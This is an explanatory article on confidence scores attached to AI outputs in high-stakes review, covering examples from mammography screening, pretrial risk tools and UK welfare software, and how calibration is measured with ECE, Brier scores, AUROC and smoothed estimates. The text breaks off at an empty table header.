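# Confidence scores and disclosure for AI outputs in high-stakes review

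## What does a confidence score tell a reviewer?

A confidence score is a number attached to a single AI output, meant to show how likely that output is to be correct, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100%. Hospitals, courts, police forces and benefit offices all use software that produces roughly this kind of number, and in most of these places a person looks at the output before anyone acts on it. High-stakes review means that a person checks an AI output before it affects someone's health, liberty, money or rights, or a public decision. The score is meant to help the reviewer decide whether to accept the output, reject it or investigate further.

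In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI system on the programme's past images. The system gave each examination scores between 0.0 and 1.0, with higher scores indicating greater suspicion of cancer. A clinic could use such a system to label the least suspicious half of examinations negative and the most suspicious 1% positive, and leave the rest to radiologists.

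Some US judges see a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The PSA is a points-based tool rather than a machine-learning system, but the judge, who makes the final decision, is in the same position as someone who reviews an AI output. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the tool uses nine factors to estimate how likely the defendant is to appear in court and to avoid a new arrest.

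The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to scan about 2 million messages a month from people who claim Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. The software flags messages that may indicate a risk of harm, and case managers decide what to do about them, according to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*. The barristers' magazine Counsel reports that DWP also scores requests for advance payments by fraud risk and sends those above a threshold to staff.

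### Where the number comes from

The simplest source of a confidence score is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as DWP's message tool. The tool searches each message for weighted words and phrases, then uses logistic regression (a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1) to calculate the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard, which doesn't show the probability itself. A classifier's probability measures how well an input fits a category, based on the training examples. Some common types of classifier produce distorted probabilities unless someone corrects them afterwards.

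A language model offers more ways to get a confidence score. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are easy to use when the answer is a single letter from a fixed list. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rescaled the model's values for the permitted options to sum to one, and used the chosen option's rescaled value as its confidence.

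Scoring a longer answer requires a rule for combining many probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, a kind of average that stops long answers from getting low scores merely because they are long. If an answer has ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, their product is about 0.35, while their geometric mean is 0.9. Both scores describe the wording, so a true statement that can be phrased in many ways may get a low probability for each phrasing. A more basic limitation, noted in *Certainty robustness* (2026), is that token probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training data rather than verified fact. Many commercial models don't expose these probabilities at all, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

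The remaining option is to ask the language model to write out a score, known as its stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, for instance, prompt for an answer from A to D together with a probability from 0 to 100. Users can request the score with the question, or afterwards by showing the model its own answer and asking how likely it is to be true. Stated confidence works with any model, but the score depends partly on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and reworded only the request for a score. The rewording moved the scores of between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. This is a small study of two models, so the percentages are rough, but a reviewer with a cut-off at 0.8 would have treated those answers differently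 only because the request was worded differently.

Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers match, or to group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they are spread across the groups. This measures how stable the model's answer is, so a model with a fixed misconception gets a high score. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all three extra answers repeated the error for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight.

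Finally, developers can train a second model to predict when the first one will be wrong. The second model is often a probe, a small model that reads the first model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that separated right from wrong answers moderately well on questions where small language models' stated confidence did little better than chance. Such predictors are limited because they learn from a particular set of past errors. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes an early predictor of this kind that performed satisfactorily on familiar material but struggled with novel tasks.

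These methods don't all behave like rough readings of the same underlying quantity. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities, case by case, in openly available models from three families. The average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. They didn't test the large commercial models, which may differ. Still, a reviewer who sees "confidence: 0.8" beside an output can't assume that another method would have given anything close to 0.8. Many other methods exist; *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 for medical consultation alone.

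### Which event the number refers to

A reviewer can't interpret a score of 0.9 without knowing what has to be true for the output to count as right. That definition can vary widely even among products that analyse the same kind of image, as two mammography products show. MammoScreen (2025) defines its score, from 1 to 10, as a level of suspicion that a lesion is malignant. Its scores for each breast and for the whole case are the highest score of any finding, according to regulatory text reproduced by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. Another product, Allix5, gives the percentage probability that a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer or develop it within five years, according to the description reproduced by Innolitics (2025). Its makers intend it for women with no known cancer, and not for detecting cancer. A radiologist who read an Allix5 percentage as the chance that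 today's image shows a tumour would be badly wrong, and couldn't discover the mistake from the number alone.

The same problem arises with the PSA, which produces separate results for failure to appear in court, new arrest and new violent arrest. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to combine them. A defendant may be quite likely to miss a hearing and very unlikely to hurt anyone, and a judge given a single "risk" figure could not see this.

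It is easy to mistake what a face recognition score measures because the number looks so much like a probability. The software turns each face into a numerical template, and the score measures how similar two templates are, as POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains. According to an expert affidavit published by the US defence lawyers' association NACDL (2019), some police systems at the time showed the score as a percentage, such as "Match 96.03%", and others as a whole number out of an unknown total. The New York Police Department's system returned 200 or more candidates per search. Nearly all the candidates on such a list must be someone other than the person in the photograph, however high their scores. A person typically reviews the output, but Noyes and Moreton, in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, also describe "lights out" systems, such as electronic passport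 gates, where a score above a similarity threshold may be enough to count as a match.

Welfare tools tend to address a narrow part of a larger question. One DWP tool matches the health condition a claimant has typed into a form to the closest entry in the department's list. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* reports 87% accuracy on 360 test cases. That figure measures how often the tool chose the right code for what the claimant wrote, and an agent separately decides whether the person is entitled to the benefit. The difference is subtler for the message tool. Its training labels came from support agents who had flagged messages by hand, looking only at those that contained particular key words. The model therefore learned to estimate the chance that an agent under the old process would have flagged a message, which overlaps with urgency but isn't the same.

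*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates confidence that a given answer from a language model is correct from confidence that the model will answer the question correctly. Agreement scores can blur this distinction. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, six times with "grant" and four times with "refuse". Some methods report 0.6, the share of the most common answer. If the reviewer is looking at a "refuse" answer, that 0.6 is the score for the opposite conclusion.

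Length adds a further complication. A government analyst may receive a summary that makes 20 factual claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported by the source documents, and errors fall independently, the chance that all 20 are supported is only about 36%. Both figures are honest descriptions of the same summary. A score for each claim is more useful here, because it points the analyst to the sentence worth checking, though it's no guarantee. Meyer and colleagues had a model write 100 short biographical claims with a score on each. Claims that the reference article contradicted still had an average score of 0.83, against 0.92 for supported ones. (Only five claims were contradicted, so this illustrates the problem and doesn't measure it.)

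### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Even when it is clear which event a score refers to, people may mean three different things when they call a system's scores good. In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system that reads each of 1,000 claims, recommends "grant" or "refuse", and attaches a confidence score. A recommendation counts as right if a full check of the file leads to the same decision.

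| Confidence score | Claims | Right | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 730 | 270 | 73% |

(Note that the score refers to the recommendation. A "refuse" with a score of 0.90 means that refusal is probably right, so the claimant is probably *not* entitled.)

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, here 73%. It takes no account of the scores.

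A system is well calibrated when its scores match how often it is correct, so 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.80 should be correct. The office's system is well calibrated at 0.90, but it is overconfident by ten percentage points at 0.70 and by five at 0.55. An officer who assumes that a score of 0.70 means 70% of claims are correct expects 90 mistakes among the 300 claims with that score, but there are 120.

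Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The office's scores discriminate somewhat, since the share of correct outputs falls from 90% to 60% to 50% as the score falls.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the office's software gave every claim a score of 0.73, it would be perfectly calibrated over these 1,000 claims but would not help the officers choose which files to open. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse case, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all of ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, the ranking of patients and every measure of discrimination would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would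 have a score low enough to advise against the more extensive surgery.

Scores from the Norwegian mammograms show why this matters. Here the event is cancer found at screening or within the following two years. Discrimination was strong. Given one random examination with cancer and one without, the one with cancer had the higher score about 92% of the time. Among the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, Hovda and colleagues counted 3,942 cancers, or about 39% of those examinations. That is about fifty times the rate in the whole sample, so the ranking is very informative. But a radiologist who took a score at the top of a 0-to-1 scale to mean that cancer was nearly certain would be wrong more often than right.

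### What the number leaves out

Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, argue that AI scores in radiology have no shared meaning on their own. One product scores from 1 to 10 and another in percent, the methods are often proprietary, and a software update can change the same image's score from 3 to 2. They want each score to come with error rates from the hospital's own past cases. In their example, which uses a 0-to-1 scale, 98% of cases scoring 0.2 or higher are false alarms, and 0.24% of cases scoring below 0.2 are missed cancers.

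A reviewer needs to know how the system produced a confidence score and which cases it has been tested on. DWP's condition-matching tool uses a language model whose training data included Reddit comments and web search questions but no past benefit claims. This makes the 360 test cases important, though it isn't necessarily a defect. The department calls that test set small.

Reviewers can just as easily overlook what evidence the system read. The matching tool receives only the words the claimant typed for the condition, while the agent also has medical evidence to check. The PSA uses its nine factors, while judges, as APPR notes, typically also have the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence and the person's ties to the community. A high score can't reflect a document the system never received, so a reviewer who has such a document has a good reason to depart from the score.

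DWP also lists non-standard spelling as a risk for its message tool, which matters when claimants write in a hurry or in a second language. It reports that only 15.3% of the tool's flags in 2024 were correct, which it expects for such a rare event, and that the tool caught 79.7% of urgent messages. A case manager who knows this will expect false alarms and will not treat the absence of a flag as proof that a message can wait.

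In the hypothetical benefits office, a reviewer sees 0.90 beside a claim. The screen doesn't show whether the system read the claimant's payslips or only the application form, or whether the test cases included two hundred self-employed claimants or none.

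## How is calibration measured?

Measuring calibration requires many outputs, each with a score and a reference answer that settles whether the output was right. In the invented benefits office, the full check of the file supplies the reference answer. A single wrong recommendation with a score of 0.90 does not show that the scores are miscalibrated, because one in ten such recommendations should be wrong.

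Written as a formula, perfect calibration means that for every score p the system gives,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) treats the share of correct outputs among those with score p as a function of p. The graph of this function is called a reliability diagram. It has the score on the horizontal axis and the share of correct outputs on the vertical axis, and a perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal. Meteorologists compiled the same kind of data in tables for rain forecasts as early as 1920.

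The office's 1,000 claims give a diagram with three points:

| Score (horizontal) | Share right (vertical) | Position | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | on the diagonal | 500 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 below it | 300 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 below it | 200 |

Points below the diagonal are overconfident and points above it are underconfident. The number of claims behind a point matters as much as its position, because a point based on five claims could land almost anywhere by chance. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) shows these numbers well in its diagrams by making the line thicker where there are more outputs. A cross marks the average score and average accuracy, and two overlaid histograms along the bottom show the scores of the correct and incorrect answers. The office's cross would be at an average score of 0.77 and an average accuracy of 0.73. If the two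 histograms largely overlap, the scores are poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, even if the line follows the diagonal closely.

### Four numbers from one table

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of outputs. Analysts sort the outputs into groups with similar scores, usually called bins, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{s}_b - a_b\right|$$

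where n is the number of outputs, n_b is the number in bin b, s̄_b is their mean score and a_b is the share that is correct. With one bin for each of the office's three scores, this is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The signed gap, a simpler measure, is the mean score minus the accuracy, here 0.77 − 0.73 = +0.04. An officer who trusts the scores would expect 770 of 1,000 recommendations to be correct, but only 730 are. A positive gap means overconfidence overall, and a negative one means underconfidence.

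The two figures agree here only because the office's system is never underconfident. In general, the ECE is at least as large as the gap, ignoring the gap's sign, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap but add up in the ECE. The ECE also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes models trained on clean labels whose average score exceeded their accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, with an ECE of 7.0%. With 10% of the labels corrupted, the average score was 4.6 points below accuracy, but the ECE was still 6.4%. (These last figures are rough because they come from a single run.) Reviewers would notice the difference despite the similar ECEs, because overconfidence lets errors through and underconfidence sends good outputs for needless checks.

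The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score s_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct recommendation with a score of 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 500 claims at 0.90 therefore add 450 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 = 45. The claims at 0.70 add 75 and those at 0.55 add 50.5, so the Brier score is 170.5 / 1,000 = 0.1705. A lower Brier score is better, and a system that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

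AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The office's 730 correct and 270 wrong recommendations form 730 × 270 = 197,100 pairs. The correct recommendation scores higher in 117,000 of them, and 54,100 are ties, so the AUROC is (117,000 + 27,050) / 197,100, or about 0.73. It equals the office's accuracy only by coincidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct output outranks every wrong one.

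### What the Brier score adds together

A Brier score of 0.1705 is hard to interpret on its own, because it mixes calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the cases. When the bins hold identical scores, as they do here, it splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{s}_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

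where a is the overall accuracy.

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. For the office, it is 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0035. It resembles the ECE but squares the errors, so one large error adds more to it than several small ones with the same total.

Resolution is the credit for sorting claims into groups that differ in accuracy. The office's groups are 90%, 60% and 50% correct, and its claims are 73% correct overall, so its resolution is 0.5 × 0.17² + 0.3 × 0.13² + 0.2 × 0.23² = 0.0301.

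Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and here equals 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971. It is largest when half the outputs are correct and falls to zero when all or none are. The total is 0.0035 − 0.0301 + 0.1971 = 0.1705, as before.

The table below compares the office's system with two variants. The first gives every claim a score of 0.73. The second keeps the office's three groups but changes 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.50, so that each group's score matches the share of claims in that group that were right.

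| | Office | Always 0.73 | Office, scores corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed gap | +0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.0035 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0301 | 0 | 0.0301 |
| Brier score | 0.1705 | 0.1971 | 0.1670 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

If the officers have time to check 200 files, the office's original scores would lead them to open the 200 claims at 0.55, where they would find 100 wrong recommendations. The constant score has a lower ECE, but with it they could only choose files at random and would find about 54.

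Correcting the scores helps little here, because miscalibration accounts for only 0.0035 of the 0.1705. The correction also leaves the AUROC unchanged, since it doesn't change the order of the claims. The next section covers how to make such corrections on real systems.

The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, though it is commonly described as a measure of calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and colleagues), for example, uses it as the main metric and states that lower values indicate better calibration. In the first two columns of the table, however, the less well calibrated system has the lower Brier score because it discriminates better. This broader scope arguably makes the Brier score the better headline figure.

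### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a system (or a person) believes that a recommendation has a 70% chance of being right. Which score should it give to minimise its expected penalty? If the true chance is q and the stated score is p, the expected Brier penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q. So stating 0.70 gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.21. Exaggerating to 1.00 would raise it to 0.30.

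Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest forecast does better, on average, than any other. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between score and outcome, an output with a 70% chance of being correct would receive an average penalty of 0.42 when scored 0.70 but only 0.30 when scored 1.00, so the rule would reward overconfidence. The ECE isn't a proper rule either. A developer judged on ECE alone can do well by giving every output the average accuracy as its score, even if the system could have distinguished more reliable outputs from less reliable ones.

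A weather forecaster who quotes the historical frequency of rain every day is automatically calibrated, but the forecasts often lack sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictions are. Gneiting and Raftery argue that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that reliability plots that leave out sharpness made it much harder to compare two ways of correcting a model's scores.

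A proper rule still doesn't make scores from different test sets comparable. If another office handles easier claims and its system is right 90% of the time, a constant score of 0.90 earns a Brier score of 0.09. That looks much better than the benefits system's 0.1705, even though a constant score can't distinguish good recommendations from bad. Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparisons only on exactly the same cases. Meteorologists partly adjust for difficulty with a skill score, the proportional improvement over a reference forecast. The benefits system's skill relative to a constant 0.73 is 1 − 0.1705/0.1971, or about 0.13, where 1 would be perfect. Skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of gaming them becomes negligible with many independent forecasts. A reference point is needed even for random guesses. In *ConfidenceBench*, someone who guesses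 blindly among four options and honestly states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

The Brier score also builds in a value judgment. Gneiting and Raftery show that it gives equal weight to every possible ratio of harm between the two kinds of mistake. For an office where a wrongful refusal is twenty times as bad as a needless check, one part of the scale matters much more than the rest, so the office also has to look at the individual points in the diagram.

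### How bins change the answer

The office's system gives only three distinct scores, so its bins are obvious. Most systems give many, so the analyst has to decide where one bin ends and the next begins.

Suppose a system gives half its outputs a score of 0.72, and 88% of those are correct. It gives the other half a score of 0.88, and 72% of those are correct. If an analyst puts all the outputs in one bin, the mean score is 0.80, the accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero. If the analyst uses two bins split at 0.80, score and accuracy differ by 0.16 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.16. The ECE of zero is misleading because the system gives the higher score to the less accurate outputs, which results in an AUROC of 0.375. The Brier score, which uses no bins, is 0.1792, worse than the 0.16 that a constant score of 0.80 would get.

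The usual choice of ten equal bins would separate 0.72 from 0.88 and catch this. But the same cancellation can happen inside any bin that holds more than one score, and narrower bins contain fewer outputs, so chance affects each bin's result more. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyzes this trade-off for models that predict a full distribution over a continuous quantity, such as temperature. In his example, the miscalibration swings between too high and too low 50 times across the scale, and its true size is 0.127. With fifty equal bins, each bin contains one complete swing, so the errors cancel and the test detects none. With thousands of bins, the 5,000 test cases are spread so thinly that random variation hides the pattern. His formula allows at most 303 bins if the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss are to total no more than 10%.

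The maximum number of bins falls steeply as the miscalibration gets smaller. For a miscalibration half as large, the formula allows fewer than 20 bins, which would again average out the swings. The only real remedy is a larger test set, and four times as many cases would restore the original limit. Scores for right and wrong answers involve the same trade-off between wide and narrow bins, though these exact limits don't apply to them.

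Language models make the binning problem worse because they tend to use a few round numbers when asked for a confidence score. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's stated scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, were concentrated on values such as 90, 95 and 100. This left most of the equal-width bins empty or nearly empty, and a small shift in a bin boundary could move a large block of answers into a different bin. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. A change of that size would turn an ECE of 0.100 into 0.087 or 0.113, which matters little when deciding whether a model is roughly calibrated but could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

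### Smoothing instead of bins

Without bins, the ECE can also change sharply when scores barely move. The constant score of 0.73 in the earlier example has an ECE of zero. If a software change moved the score to 0.7301 for the recommendations that happen to be right and to 0.7299 for the rest, every output at 0.7301 would be correct and every output at 0.7299 would be wrong. The ECE would jump from 0 to 0.39, although no score moved by more than 0.0001.

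Błasiok and Nakkiran's remedy, SmoothECE, replaces bins with a sliding average. It works as follows.

- For each output, take the residual, which is the outcome minus the score. A correct output at 0.90 has a residual of +0.1 and a wrong one has −0.9.
- At each point on the scale, average the residuals of all outputs, with the closest ones counting most. A bell-shaped curve of width σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance.
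- Take the absolute value of this average at each point, and average again over the scale, weighted by how many outputs lie nearby.

In one formula, with K_σ for the bell curve and t for a point on the scale,

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[K_\sigma(t, s)\,(y - s)\right]\right| dt$$

The width σ must still be chosen, and letting the analyst choose it freely would be no better than letting them choose the bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the error never rises as the width grows, so the error equals the width at exactly one value of σ, which they use. The analyst therefore has nothing to tune, and the method uses a larger width for a badly calibrated system and a smaller one for a nearly calibrated system.

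For the benefits office, the smoothed error is 0.04, the same as the ECE, because all the miscalibration is in one direction and nothing cancels. For the backwards system with scores of 0.72 and 0.88, it is about 0.10, whatever the choice of bins. The tiny software change moves the smoothed error from 0 to about 0.006. A system's distance from calibration is the smallest average change in its scores that would make it perfectly calibrated. The smoothed error is always at least half this distance and at most twice its square root.

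Chidambaram (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared ordinary binned ECE with a different smoothed version on trained image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely, which suggests that analysts may often avoid the theoretical defects in practice. The result seems less reassuring for language models' stated scores, which pile up on a few values. Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves recommend plain bins when a system can give only a small set of scores, like a Finnish rain forecast in steps of 10%. Each score can then have its own bin, as in the benefits office.

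### How many outputs a test needs

A calibration test estimates the share of correct outputs from a sample, so the result depends partly on chance. If 90 of 100 outputs with the same confidence score are correct, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or ±6 percentage points. The system's long-run accuracy at that score could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Halving the margin requires four times as many outputs.

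The benefits office's 1,000 claims are split across three scores, so the estimate for each score is less precise than the total suggests. The margin of error is 2.6 percentage points for the 500 claims scored 0.90, 5.5 for the 300 scored 0.70, and 6.9 for the 200 scored 0.55. The ten-point overconfidence at 0.70 is therefore well beyond what chance would explain, but the five-point overconfidence at 0.55 may be due to chance.

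Sampling error adds noise to the ECE and also biases it upwards, because the formula takes absolute values and so counts chance deviations in either direction as error. If a perfectly calibrated system's scores all lie close to 0.9, and an analyst sorts 1,000 of its outputs by score into ten bins of 100, the expected ECE is around 0.024. With only 100 outputs, ten per bin, it is around 0.07. A supplier with a small test set could therefore look worse than a competitor with a large one, even if both systems are perfectly calibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of ECE that squares the errors, that this bias is inherent in binning and becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the sample size.

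These calculations assume that the outputs are independent, but often they aren't. If researchers ask a language model 100 questions ten times each, they get 1,000 answers, but one misunderstood question may produce ten wrong ones. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the question as the unit of evidence, and show that a test that counts each answer separately can wrongly reject a well-calibrated score. Similarly, if 40 of the office's claims came from one employer whose payslips the system can't read, they would be closer to one observation than to 40.

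### When the reference answer is wrong

Every figure so far assumes the reference answers are correct. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that when some of them are wrong, the accuracy terms in the calibration formula change but the confidence terms don't.

Suppose the office's full checks reach the wrong decision in 5% of claims, at random. Some correct recommendations then look wrong, and a few wrong ones look correct. If recommendations scored 0.90 are really 90% correct, they appear to be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% correct. They are perfectly calibrated but appear overconfident by four points, and the office's measured ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.063. If the error rate is known, an analyst can recover the true 90% by calculating (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90. The same work gives a similarly corrected calibration measure for any number of answer categories.

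The correction assumes that checkers make mistakes at random, which is a strong assumption when the checkers are human. Suppose the officers see the AI's recommendation while they check the file, and accept one in five of its wrong ones. Measured accuracy then rises to 92%, 68% and 60% in the three groups. The ECE drops to 0.026 and the signed gap becomes −0.014, so an overconfident system looks slightly underconfident. A larger sample would not reveal this bias. Reviewers can guard against it by deciding the reference answers without seeing the AI's output. Having a second person decide some of the answers again shows how often people disagree.

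Many tests of language models use another model to grade the answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. Dey and colleagues, who use automated grading, warn that the grades can reflect the grader's bias and that repeated grading doesn't measure all such errors. If both models have learned the same false claim, the grader will mark it correct every time.

### What a clean audit establishes

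Even after an office has done all this, a statistical audit that finds "no significant miscalibration" does not prove that the confidence scores are well calibrated.

Dey and colleagues give a compact example of what can lie behind it. A model gives every answer a score of 0.8, and 80% of its answers are correct. The other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, so an audit that looks only at scores has nothing to find, yet anyone who could see the question would know exactly which answers to distrust. They split the squared error of any such score into three parts:

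$$\text{squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{hidden information} + \text{mapping error}$$

Noise is what nobody could predict from the available inputs. Hidden information is what someone could predict from the question and answer but not from the score. Mapping error is ordinary miscalibration. In the example, all of the squared error, 0.16, is hidden information. For the benefits office, the mapping error is 0.0035, the reliability term from earlier, and the other 0.1670 is some mixture of noise and hidden information. Separating those two requires knowing more about the claims than their scores and outcomes.

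Their audit uses such features. For the model that confuses minutes with hours, each correct answer has a residual of +0.2 and each wrong one −0.8. Multiplying the residuals of two answers to different questions gives +0.64 if both are wrong, +0.04 if both are correct, and −0.16 if only one is correct. The average over all pairs is exactly zero, which is why a test based on the score alone finds nothing. If only pairs of the same type are counted, such as two time conversions, the negative products drop out and the average is about 0.075. The full method uses a graded measure of similarity instead of "same type", and simulates how large the average could get by chance.

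What this audit can find depends on the features it uses. Dey and colleagues built cases in which two subgroups had opposite errors that cancelled at every score. The audit detected these errors when its features distinguished the subgroups, but a test of the scores alone could not. The scores-only test did better when the score itself was distorted. An audit of the benefits system that has no field for self-employment could easily miss an error confined to self-employed claimants.

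Sample size also limits the measurement. If the overconfidence at 0.55 is real and the true accuracy is 50%, a standard test on 200 claims would detect it only about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the office would need around 780 claims at that score. Dey and colleagues prove for their own audit that failing to reject calibration does not guarantee that the remaining error is small.

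A clean result shows only that the data are compatible with calibration for cases like those in the sample, with these reference answers and these features. It is more valuable with a larger sample, because a large error of the kind the audit looks for would then probably have shown up. An interval is more informative than a verdict. From "overconfident by 5 points, give or take 7," the office can see that it hasn't proved a problem at 0.55 but also hasn't ruled out overconfidence of 12 points.

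A positive finding also needs care, because a test at the usual 5% level flags one in twenty perfectly calibrated systems. In one of Dey and colleagues' simulations, the version of the test that learned its own features flagged 126 of 2,000, or 6.3%, slightly more than it should, and their follow-up didn't explain why. They also state that neither a low calibration error nor a clean audit establishes that a system is safe for high-stakes use. That seems right to me, since a system with calibrated scores can still be wrong far too often.

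### Figures to report together

No single one of these figures is safe to quote alone. Some researchers already report several versions side by side. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), for instance, gives the Brier score and ECE with different numbers and types of bins, and adds SmoothECE with 95% intervals from 1,000 resamplings of the data. A buyer or a reviewing office could reasonably ask for less than that. For the benefits system, a minimum set would look like this, with 95% margins in brackets:

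| Figure | Benefits office |
| --- | --- |
| Test cases | 1,000 claims, each with a full check of the file |
| Accuracy | 0.73 (±0.03) |
| Mean score minus accuracy | +0.04 (±0.03) |
| Share right at 0.90 | 90% of 500 claims (±2.6 points) |
| Share right at 0.70 | 60% of 300 claims (±5.5 points) |
| Share right at 0.55 | 50% of 200 claims (±6.9 points) |
| ECE | 0.04, with one bin per score |
| Brier score | 0.1705 (±0.013), against 0.1971 for a constant score |
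| AUROC | 0.73 (±0.03) |

The first row should also state who decided the reference answers, whether they could see the AI's recommendation, and how claims without a usable answer from the system were handled. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are. If the benefits system had returned no recommendation for another 150 claims and the office had dropped them from the test, every figure in the table would describe only the claims that were easy enough for the system to answer.

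## How well calibrated are current language models, and can their scores be repaired?

Developers of language models rarely publish figures like those in the table above. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration, though they meant the review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. An office that wants to know how far to trust a model's scores therefore has to rely on outside researchers, who mostly test models on exam questions and puzzles.

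### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench from 200 multiple-choice questions that the first author wrote by hand and kept private, so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong answer, and a quarter ask for an exact word from a well-known text. The rest ask for facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went through all the questions three times and stated a confidence with each answer.

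Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the baseline for guessing blindly and reporting confidence honestly. Higher accuracy also improves the Brier score, so these scores don't measure calibration alone. The table shows six of the models and a human volunteer. The "constant score" column gives the Brier score each would get by using their overall accuracy as the confidence score for every answer.

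| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with a constant score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
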